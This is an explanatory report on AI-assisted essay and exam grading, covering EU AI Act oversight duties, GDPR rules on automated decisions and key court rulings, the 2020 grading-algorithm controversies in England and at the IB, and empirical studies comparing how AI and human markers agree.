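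Clause (c) requires that the teacher be able to interpret the system's output correctly. A suggested mark of 62 might be a total of rubric points or a prediction of what a human marker would give, and the teacher must be able to tell which. Showing a score for each criterion, with the passages that support it, would help.

Under clause (d), a teacher must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, the teacher must be able to mark a particular essay without the software, enter 42 in place of a suggested 36, and correct a mark already in the record. A gradebook that locked the AI's mark on arrival would be hard to reconcile with this clause. The Act does not require the teacher to give a reason.

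**Clause (e)** requires that a person be able to intervene in the system or stop it safely. A grading system therefore needs a "stop" button. For example, if a lecturer notices that the software is marking 150 essays against last year's rubric, they should be able to halt the run before any marks reach students.

### Why Article 14 does not ban automatic grades

The five clauses give the overseer the means to intervene, but none requires a person to look at a mark before it becomes official. A system is not unlawful just because a teacher never uses those means.

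The Act does require human confirmation for some biometric identification, but not for grading. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must generally verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before the deployer acts on it. Article 26(10) bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a system that identifies people biometrically after the event. Since the legislators wrote these rules for biometrics, they probably chose not to write one for grades.

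The best argument for a stricter reading rests on the word "effectively". If a university released 5,000 marks automatically and one administrator could change any of them, an authority could reasonably find that nobody was overseeing the system effectively. The safeguards must also match the system's autonomy, so software that sets marks by itself should need more checking than software that suggests them. But a university could meet that demand by checking a sample of marks and any unusual ones, so even on this argument a teacher would not have to confirm every mark.

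Auto-confirmation could therefore be lawful under Article 14 if teachers had enough time and information to object before the deadline. It would probably be unlawful under the Greek decision, which requires staff to check the AI's output in every case. Article 26(3) preserves deployers' other duties under EU and national law, which leaves room for stricter national rules like this one. The closest EU law comes to banning auto-confirmation is Article 22 of the GDPR, which sets a separate test for decisions made without human involvement.

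### What a school has to do

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A teaching assistant who can see a suggested mark but may not change it lacks the necessary authority. The Act doesn't define support, but a teacher who has one weekend to check 150 scripts could reasonably say they lack it.

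This is more demanding than the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which already applies. Since the Omnibus amended it, Article 4 only requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any specific level.

A school must also make sure any input it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Scanned handwriting might not meet this requirement if the tool was designed for typed essays. The school must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs. If it has reason to believe the system poses a risk within the meaning of the Act, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules.

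Before using a grading system, schools that are public authorities must also check that it is in the EU database, and they may not use it if it isn't. As employers, schools must tell affected staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty would probably cover teachers if the system monitored their marking, but it is less clear that a teacher who only receives suggested marks is "subject to" the system.

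Deployers must also inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or assists in making them. This includes advisory marks, so a university must tell students that it uses the system even if a lecturer always has the final say. This duty does not require a label on each comment. Article 50 has separate rules on AI-generated content.

### The impact assessment

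Many schools and universities will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 places this duty on bodies governed by public law and on private bodies that provide public services. *Recital 96* gives education as an example of such a service, so private schools can also be covered.

The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain. For essay-marking software, a university would describe where in its grading process it uses the software, for how long and how often. It would identify the students likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer, such as lower marks for people writing in a second language. It would also explain how lecturers oversee the software and what happens if something goes wrong, including how students can complain.

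The university must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, but the Act does not require it to wait for approval. The university must update the assessment if the facts change, for example if a tool introduced for weekly quizzes also starts marking final essays.

Deployers may share much of the paperwork. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or the provider's, and the Omnibus lets it refer to or include parts of its data-protection assessment. The EU's AI Office must also produce a template. This will save small schools a lot of work, but hundreds of them risk submitting nearly the same document, with little about how their own teachers mark.

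*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that national authorities can exceed, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers. If that is right, a country could require schools to assess a grading tool more rigorously, but it would have much less freedom to impose extra design requirements on the company that makes it.

### The right to an explanation

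According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a student who gets a bad result can ask the school to explain it only if the school based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the student in a similarly significant way, and the student must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

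A mark that a teacher confirmed could still qualify, because the phrase "on the basis of" does not require the AI to have decided alone. Failing a course would probably be significant enough, especially if it put the student's enrolment at risk, but one low mark on a quiz worth 5% of the course grade probably would not.

A student who meets the conditions is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If a lecturer accepted a mark of 36 suggested by the AI, the university would presumably have to disclose this and explain why the essay earned that mark. The article does not give the student a right to a re-mark.

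AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR has an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. It could still matter for advisory grading if the GDPR right turns out to require that a person had little involvement in the decision.

### Dates and penalties

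The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply, and delayed them. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the necessary authorities. For education systems listed in Annex III, Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, under which that chapter applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. On paper, students already have a right to an explanation. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A school could refuse a request today on that ground. The student could reply that the EU postponed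 other duties but not this right, and only a court can settle the dispute.

Existing products also get a grace period. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch grading tools before December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 ended this exemption in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. How long the exemption lasts may also depend on whether replacing a tool's language model counts as a significant design change, which seems likely to cause disputes because companies replace these models so often.

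The Act's penalties are larger and more definite than those in the national rules on AI in schools. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most of the duties on providers and deployers. The Act also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority. A student could complain that the university never disclosed its use of AI, or that the lecturer had no power to change the AI's mark. A complaint that no lecturer read the essay would be weaker, because the Act does not expressly require anyone to read it.

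## When does a teacher's involvement count in data-protection law?

A teacher's involvement counts if the teacher can change the mark, knows enough to judge it, and weighs it against the student's work before it takes effect. Clicking "accept" is not enough. This test comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. The UK had the same rule until February 2026, when it adopted a looser one that lets universities automate many grades if students can challenge them.

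### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In a case about credit scores, the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The court treats the article as a ban in principle, so a university can break it even if no student objects.

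An essay mark is probably a decision, because the court gives that word a broad meaning, but a quiz score from an answer key probably isn't. Draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). An answer key is a rule of that kind, whereas a language model has to evaluate the essay.

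Whether a grade has a "similarly significant" effect depends on its consequences. The ICO lists "awarding grades" among decisions that may have such an effect. A school-leaving grade that determines university entry surely qualifies, unlike a score on a practice draft.

Coursework marks are a harder case. In the earlier example, six marks on an essay decided whether the student passed the course, but a classmate with 70 in the exam would have passed either way. If students write the essay before the exam, the university can't know which of them the essay mark will affect most. For such cases, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can confidently separate the two groups.

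### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. None of these exceptions fits ordinary marking well.

A fee-paying student's contract with the university hardly makes automatic marking necessary if lecturers can mark the essays. An online course with 20,000 students would have a better case for necessity. Consent is doubtful when the institution asking for it also awards the student's grade, and someone would still have to mark the essays of those who refused. A country could pass a law authorising automatic grades, though Greece has done the opposite. Schools have a further difficulty because, under recital 71 of the GDPR, such automated decisions "should not concern a child". Recitals guide interpretation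 and are not binding, but a court would probably take this one seriously.

Even under an exception, the student must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human intervention here means a review after the automated decision. The ICO quotes the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, as saying the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision.

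A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. A solely automated decision may use this data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A student's essay about their own depression contains health data, so a university that marks essays automatically might have to keep that essay out of the system.

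### What the regulators expect of a reviewer

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision takes effect. According to an ICO post summarising its own and the EDPB's guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They have to weigh it up and interpret it, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

Under the ICO's more detailed 2026 draft, reviewers should understand the system's outputs, limits and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision. In essay marking, that data is mainly the student's essay, so a lecturer who reads only the AI's comments has not considered the main data behind the mark.

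The draft also expects this for every decision, so spot-checks are not enough. If a head of department reads 15 essays out of 150, the other 135 marks remain solely automated. This is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act, which checking a sample might satisfy.

The ICO also requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision. Auto-confirmation fails this test unless a teacher has already considered the mark. The lecturer's power to correct the mark later does not count as involvement in the original decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either, so a lecturer could not rely on having written the rubric or uploaded the essays.

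In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement. A university could handle academic warnings the same way, with software that flags failed courses and a tutor who examines the student's record and decides whether to issue one.

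The ICO asks organisations to keep a record of how the person took part, but its guidance sets no minimum reading time and no maximum rate of agreement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that some organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The CJEU's credit-score case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

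A company that sells marking software could say the same: the tool suggests a mark and the teacher decides.

The CJEU did not accept this for credit scores. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. On those facts, the score played "a determining role", and the CJEU held that producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

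The court was also concerned that treating scoring as only preparation would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions. OQ could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would have made no decision, or from the lender, because a lender generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. The law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score for someone else to use.

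### Could a suggested mark already be the decision?

Suppose a lecturer accepts 147 of 150 suggested marks. A student who failed could argue that the lecturer "draws strongly" on the software, as the banks did on SCHUFA's scores, and that the real decision came before the lecturer confirmed the mark. In SCHUFA's case, the court looked at how lenders used the score in practice and rejected the argument that it was only preparatory. If the student's argument succeeded, the lecturer's confirmation would come too late to count as human involvement in the decision, and the suggested mark would itself need one of the three exceptions.

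But a lecturer who accepts 147 of 150 suggested marks may have done so without opening the essays, or may have read all 150 and agreed with 147 of the suggestions. If the acceptance rate alone decided whether the lecturer's involvement counted, a tool would become harder to use lawfully as it became more accurate, which can't be what the court intended.

The lecturer can also check the AI's mark by marking the essay from scratch, whereas the bank generally can't check a SCHUFA score because it doesn't know how SCHUFA produced it.

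The gap in protection is also smaller if the university runs the software itself, because it is then responsible for both the suggested mark and the final grade, and the student can take any complaint to one body. The student's argument is stronger if a separate company produces the marks, keeps its method secret and sends only numbers to an exam board.

The ruling also may not apply far beyond its facts. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, it is unclear whether a credit score is a decision at all, and the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used it. A court hearing a case about grades would need its own findings on how teachers use suggested marks.

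On balance, a suggested mark should fall under SCHUFA if it effectively determines the result, but not if the teacher reaches the same result by reading the work. The acceptance rate is a reason to investigate, but better evidence would be whether the teacher opened the essays, chose a mark before seeing the suggestion, and rejected suggestions that were plainly wrong. The law does not presume how often teachers reject such suggestions, which is an empirical question.

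### What a student can ask to see

In *Nowak* (C-434/16), the CJEU ruled in 2017 that an exam candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked to see his script. The ruling lets candidates request access to their scripts, but not correct wrong answers afterwards. A candidate could still object if, for example, the examiners had mixed up two scripts.

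The same reasoning probably applies to AI comments and suggested marks, since they are also assessments of the student's work. If a lecturer changed a suggested mark of 36 to 42 and the university kept both, the student could probably ask to see the 36. Universities should expect such requests when they decide what to record in a usage log.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which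 would weigh the competing interests.

This would be difficult for a language model, because the reasons it generates may not describe how it arrived at the mark. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result could help. A university could regrade the essay with better evidence in one paragraph and report the new mark, but the comparison would be less useful if the mark also changed between identical runs.

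The GDPR gives this right to an explanation only for solely automated decisions. If a lecturer genuinely reviewed the mark, the student may not have this right and would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

In 2020, a dispute over human involvement in grading affected hundreds of thousands of students in England, which had cancelled its summer exams because of COVID-19. Schools instead sent exam boards an estimated grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed a statistical model to make the results comparable with those of earlier years.

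For most classes, the model predicted how many students should get each grade, using the school's past results and its students' prior attainment. It then assigned the grades in the teachers' rank order. If it predicted one fail in a class of 20, the lowest-ranked student failed, even if the teacher had estimated a C. Students in very small classes kept their teachers' estimated grades. The model did not analyse any student's work, so it was quite different from software that marks essays, although later accounts often call it AI.

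Students received their A-level results, which many needed for university entry, on 13 August. Cyndecka reports in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR* that nearly 40% of grades across England, Wales and Northern Ireland were lower than teachers' assessments. In England, the model lowered about 36% of grades by one grade and about 3% by two. Cyndecka also reports that state schools and students from the most deprived backgrounds suffered much more than private schools and the wealthiest students.

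Ofqual said that its model involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part in decisions on grades. The rankings were indeed human judgements, and they strongly affected who got which grade. But a ranking did not set the grade itself, so a teacher could put a student third in the class without knowing whether third place would mean an A or a C. The teacher also could not change the result before it came out.

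Under the ICO's current draft, the teachers would seem to have supplied input. Cyndecka likewise argues, about a similar model for the International Baccalaureate (IB), an international school diploma, that including teacher predictions among the inputs does not take the calculation outside Article 22. The exam boards' involvement is harder to assess, because it would matter whether their staff considered individual students or only approved the model's results.

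No court settled the question. On 17 August, after student protests, the authorities replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' estimates, except where the model had given a higher grade.

### Norway and the International Baccalaureate

The IB also cancelled its exams in 2020, and more than 170,000 students received grades from its model. The model combined coursework, teachers' predictions and a "school context" factor based on how earlier predictions had compared with results. Every student taking a subject at the same level in the same school got the same factor. Thousands of students received grades substantially different from their predicted ones.

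Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the IB insisted its model was not an algorithm. O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* reports that external examiners had reviewed the coursework. People were therefore more involved in assessing students' work than in England, at least before the adjustment for school context.

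On 8 August, Norway's data-protection authority issued a draft decision ordering the IB to redo its grades. It relied on three general GDPR principles:

- **Fairness.** The model judged students partly on other people's past results, so a good student at a school with weak results could lose marks.
- **Transparency.** The IB had not properly explained how it calculated the grades, despite their importance for students' futures.
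- **Accuracy.** A school's history might not reflect what an individual student could do.

The IB had until 21 August to respond to the draft. It then adjusted its results using predicted grades and coursework, according to Gulf News' *Board announces decision after students around the world complained about low grades* (2020). Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) quotes the IB's assurance that no student would receive a lower grade than before.

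The Norwegian approach matters for advisory marking because these principles apply to any use of personal data, even if a teacher makes the final decision. If software systematically undermarked students writing in a second language and lecturers confirmed its marks, the university could still breach the duty of fairness. The objection to using school context would not apply to a tool that uses only the essay, but the objection about transparency could be harder to answer for a language model than for a formula with three components.

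### The UK's looser rule

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR (the version of the EU's data-protection law that the UK kept after Brexit) with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

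The new text explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The biggest change is in how the law treats decisions that meet this definition. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

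A UK university may now let software set a final grade if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides four safeguards. It must tell students about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Data-protection law would therefore allow a university in Belfast to use auto-confirmation on these conditions, while one in Dublin would need an exception under Article 22 if the mark had a significant effect. Exam regulators and universities can still set stricter rules.

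The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) still restricts automated decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data. Automatic marking would therefore be risky for a theology course where students write about their own faith, or a nursing course where they write about their own health. The UK also bars automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for certain pre-approved public-interest purposes.

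Subject to Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement is meaningful and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. The regulations could say whether a coursework mark has such an effect, or whether clicking "accept all" is meaningful involvement.

For now, universities have only the ICO's draft guidance to go on, including its statements on grades and spot-checks. The ICO opened its consultation on 31 March 2026. In August, the law firm Edwin Coe wrote in *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching* that it expected the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

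## How well does AI mark, compared with people?

On short answers with clear criteria, the best models now agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other. They do less well on essays. In 2026, three leading models put only about half of a set of British university essays in the same degree class as the human marker did. They also tended to give weak essays too many marks and strong ones too few. But people disagree about essays too, often by more than students realise, so an AI's error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate to compare it with.

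### Three measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of pieces of work that two markers give the same mark. Adjacent agreement also counts near misses, usually marks one point apart. Both depend on the scale, since two markers will match far more often on a scale of 0 to 4 than 0 to 100. Both can also be high by chance. For example, if almost everyone in a class deserves a 3, a program that gives every student a 3 will look accurate.

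Researchers therefore often report quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got grade $i$ from the person and grade $j$ from the AI. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the AI had assigned the same set of grades to the essays at random. Because the formula squares each difference, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

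Suppose a teacher and an AI each grade ten essays from 1 to 5.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The AI matches the teacher on six essays and is one grade off on four, so exact agreement is 60% and adjacent agreement is 100%. The squared differences add up to 4. If the AI had assigned the same ten grades to the essays at random, that total would average 40. Kappa is therefore 1 − 4/40 = 0.90, which looks excellent even though 40% of the grades differ from the teacher's. If 2 is the lowest pass, the AI has passed a student who should have failed (B) and failed one who should have passed (C).

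*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* tested several models on school mathematics answers, mostly scored from 0 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same score as the human raters on 53.9% of answers, but its kappa was 0.808, just above the 0.80 that the study calls the conventional threshold for operational use. A testing body that looked only at kappa could therefore approve a model whose score differed from the human score on almost half the answers.

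### How often people agree

The best data on human marking come from England's exam boards. They mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's marking, without saying which ones, and compare the two marks. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marking events from the summer 2017 exams, nearly all of them checks of this kind, in *Marking consistency metrics* (Ofqual, 2018). They estimated how likely a student was to get the "definitive" grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would have produced.

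For a whole qualification, the probability of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one that combined English language and literature. The probability of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95 in every qualification. The risk of a wrong grade was greatest near a grade boundary, where a single mark can change the grade.

Agreement is lower on a single paper than on a whole qualification, because a harsh examiner on one paper may be offset by a generous one on the next. Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* puts the average probability of receiving the ‘correct’ grade at just over 50% for English literature, about 85% for physics and about 95% for French. The literature figure is for one exam paper (Dickens, *Half of English Literature exam papers not given ‘correct’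 grade, Ofqual finds*).

HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* interprets Ofqual's results as showing that one grade in four is wrong. "Wrong" may be too strong. Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers could legitimately receive more than one mark, but the exam boards' systems record only one. The figures are also old. Sherwood notes that Ofqual published them by subject only once, in November 2018.

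These examiners had a detailed mark scheme and someone checking their work. University markers often have less of both, and they agree less. In a 1997 study of a British psychology degree, correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses, where 1 means the two sets of marks rise and fall together exactly. In another study, pairs of examiners marked university exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and the correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

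### Short answers and mathematics

In the school mathematics test, GPT-5 did much better than Claude Sonnet 4. It gave the same score as the human raters on 83.9% of answers, with a kappa of 0.951. Human raters' scores on the Massachusetts state tests correlate at 0.95 to 0.97, so on this kind of question GPT-5's scores were about as consistent with human scores as human scores are with one another.

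A study from Turkey found far less agreement. Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site, reports that Hasan Fehmi Özdemir compared how three teachers and four AI tools marked answers to mathematical reasoning exercises from 196 students in Şırnak. The tools, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek, used the same marking scale but were given no marked examples. They ranked some students much as the teachers did, but gave exactly the same mark only about three times in ten. Some of the tools also credited students with reasoning that their answers did not contain.

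How researchers set up the marking may matter as much as which model does it, so the gap between 30% and 84% is not clear evidence that newer models mark better. The two studies used different questions and marking scales, and an older model has also done well in mathematics. *Can we use GPT-4 as a mathematics evaluator in education* compared GPT-4 with three experts on 4,180 open-ended answers from 380 sixth-graders and found high consistency in most instances.

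The type of question also matters. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.886 between human graders and Gemini, the best of the models it tested. Agreement varied with how much thinking a question demanded and was highest on the first of the study's four levels.

A specific rubric usually helps AI mark short answers. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT-4 marked 60 medical students' answers. Its marks were 0.37 to 0.47 points higher than the human graders' on a five-point scale, but the difference disappeared when it had a rubric for each question. In another test, on handwritten answers by Turkish undergraduates, set criteria raised agreement from low to high.

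A rubric cannot make a weak model accurate, though. Xiaoming Zhai of the University of Georgia led a test of the model Mixtral on middle school science answers. According to *Grading with AI* (2025), Mixtral's accuracy against human graders was 33.5% with a rubric it wrote itself and just over 50% with one written by people. The model tended to rely on keywords. If a student mentioned a rise in temperature, it treated this as understanding that the particles were moving faster.

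### University essays

The most thorough recent test on essays is by Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They collected 761 psychology assignments that had counted towards degrees at three British universities. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the assignments out of 100. They tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate for each model, and tested it on the other 608.

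The table gives the lowest and highest result among the three models at each university.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical mark | 14–32% | 17–21% | 10–15% |
| Within three marks | 38–49% | 37–45% | 26–29% |
| Same degree class | 55–62% | 48–57% | 34–37% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.48–0.61 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Average error, in marks | 5.0–6.3 | 5.1–5.9 | 8.3–8.6 |

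At Cambridge, the best model's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.67, which is within the range for two human markers. At the other two universities, the best model's correlation was slightly below 0.47, the bottom of that range. GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan, so a university cannot safely choose a model based on another university's results.

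Kappa can also make marking look worse than it is. When the researchers averaged the three models' marks, the average error was 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but kappa was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham. Nottingham's human marks were bunched more closely together, so even random marks would not have been far out. Kappa adjusts for agreement expected by chance, so it was lower there.

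It is hard to explain why the models' average error was larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. The wider spread of the Manchester students' marks accounts for only about an eighth of the difference. The University of Cambridge adds that all the Manchester essays were coursework, while its own were written in exam halls. But Corsi and colleagues found that the type of assignment did not predict the size of the error within a university. Inconsistent human marking could also have contributed, but each assignment had only one official mark, so the researchers could not measure consistency.

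A smaller study by researchers at Cardiff, Sheffield Hallam and Melbourne shows that averages can hide large errors. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words each from a British university. The average AI mark was usually within a few points of the human average of 66.1, but the AI's overall marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it.

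The differences were larger still on the seven separate criteria, such as content and organisation. One model, under one set of instructions, gave 16 marks too many on average for content. The 40-mark gap in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* is also for a single criterion on one essay. Errors on different criteria partly cancel out in the total, so the score for each criterion may be less reliable than the total. This is a problem for tools that show those scores to help the teacher check the AI's work.

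Literature reviews have not settled how accurately AI marks. Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* cites Crompton and Burke's 2026 systematic review of 72 studies, but only as evidence that university teachers use generative AI for grading and feedback, not of how well it marks.

### Compression towards the middle

All three models in the psychology study pulled marks towards about 61. When human markers put two essays 10 marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. Essays that people had marked below 50 got 11.6 marks too many, while first-class essays, marked at 70 or above, got 11.9 too few. The errors were small for the many essays in the low 60s.

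Kay and colleagues found that AI compressed marks into an even narrower range. They estimate that the AI would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked at 80.

Some of this effect would appear with any second marker. An essay with a very low mark may have had a harsh examiner, and a second person would probably give it more. If two people's marks have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, essays that the first person marks 10 apart will be 6 apart on average in the second person's marks. At a correlation of 0.47, the bottom of the human range, they will be 4.7 apart. In the AI's marks they are only 2.5 to 3 apart, so human inconsistency can't explain all of the compression.

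The problem is also hard to fix. Corsi and colleagues told the models not to bunch their marks in the middle, which made Claude less accurate and improved none of the others. Claude was too harsh overall, so adding 3.9 to each of its marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Stretching the marks back out to the human range raised the average error again, because it also magnified the individual mistakes.

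Using several models did not solve the problem either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They also agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. A university that had a second model check the first one's marks could easily mistake a shared bias for confirmation that the marks were right.

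When different examiners mark a student's papers, their errors partly cancel out. A model that marks excellent essays too low will probably do so on every paper, so its errors add up over a whole degree.

In the invented opening example, the AI suggested 36 for an essay that the lecturer marked at 42. These studies suggest that AI more often marks weak work too high than too low. Based on the psychology averages, an essay that a lecturer would fail at 36 might get a suggested mark in the high 40s. The student would then pass, and nobody would have an obvious reason to complain.

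### Is AI lenient?

How well AI marks depends on the model and how people use it. In the bioscience study, seven of the eight combinations of model and instructions gave a higher average mark than the human markers, by up to 7.3 marks. The eighth gave an average 3.6 marks lower. In the psychology study, all three models gave lower average marks than people, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks depending on the model and the university.

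Models can also give different marks to the same work. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) had three models mark a set of oral exams out of 20. Gemini's marks averaged 16.3, GPT-5's 13.7 and Claude's 13.0. After each model received the others' marks and could revise its own, the gap between Gemini and Claude fell to about one mark. If a school used only one of these models, a student's result would depend partly on which one it used.

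The way a teacher submits essays can also affect the marks. Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT each essay in a new chat, then gave it all 50 one after another in the same chat. The second method produced the highest average marks from both versions, about 7 above the human average, and the most compression. Many teachers would work this way because they would only have to paste the rubric once. The researchers could not explain the effect, but they suspect the model's standard drifted upwards as it went along.

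They also showed ChatGPT some human marks, with and without the human feedback, so that it could copy the standard, but this brought only modest and inconsistent improvements.

### The same script marked twice

Newer models can give much more repeatable marks than ChatGPT-4 did in the test that Carnegie Mellon cites. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of assignments stayed in the same degree class every time. But with the least stable model, about one student in eight could have ended up in a different class on a rerun.

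The researchers ran the models through a programming interface, with a setting that minimises random variation. Most teachers use a chat window, where they have less control. Kay and colleagues also used a chat window, and measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each essay gets the same mark on every run. For overall marks, it was 0.97 for GPT-4o but only 0.82 for the newer GPT-5.1 Instant. On one criterion, it was 0.50 for the newer model.

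Results in mathematics also conflict. The tools in Özdemir's study gave different marks when he submitted the same answers again, but *Image-native automated scoring of handwritten mathematical responses* reports almost perfect stability across repeated sessions.

Repeatability matters for fairness because identical essays should get the same mark, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. The models in the psychology study gave nearly the same marks when they marked an essay again, yet their marks for the best and worst essays were off by more than 11 marks on average.

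### Language background and student groups

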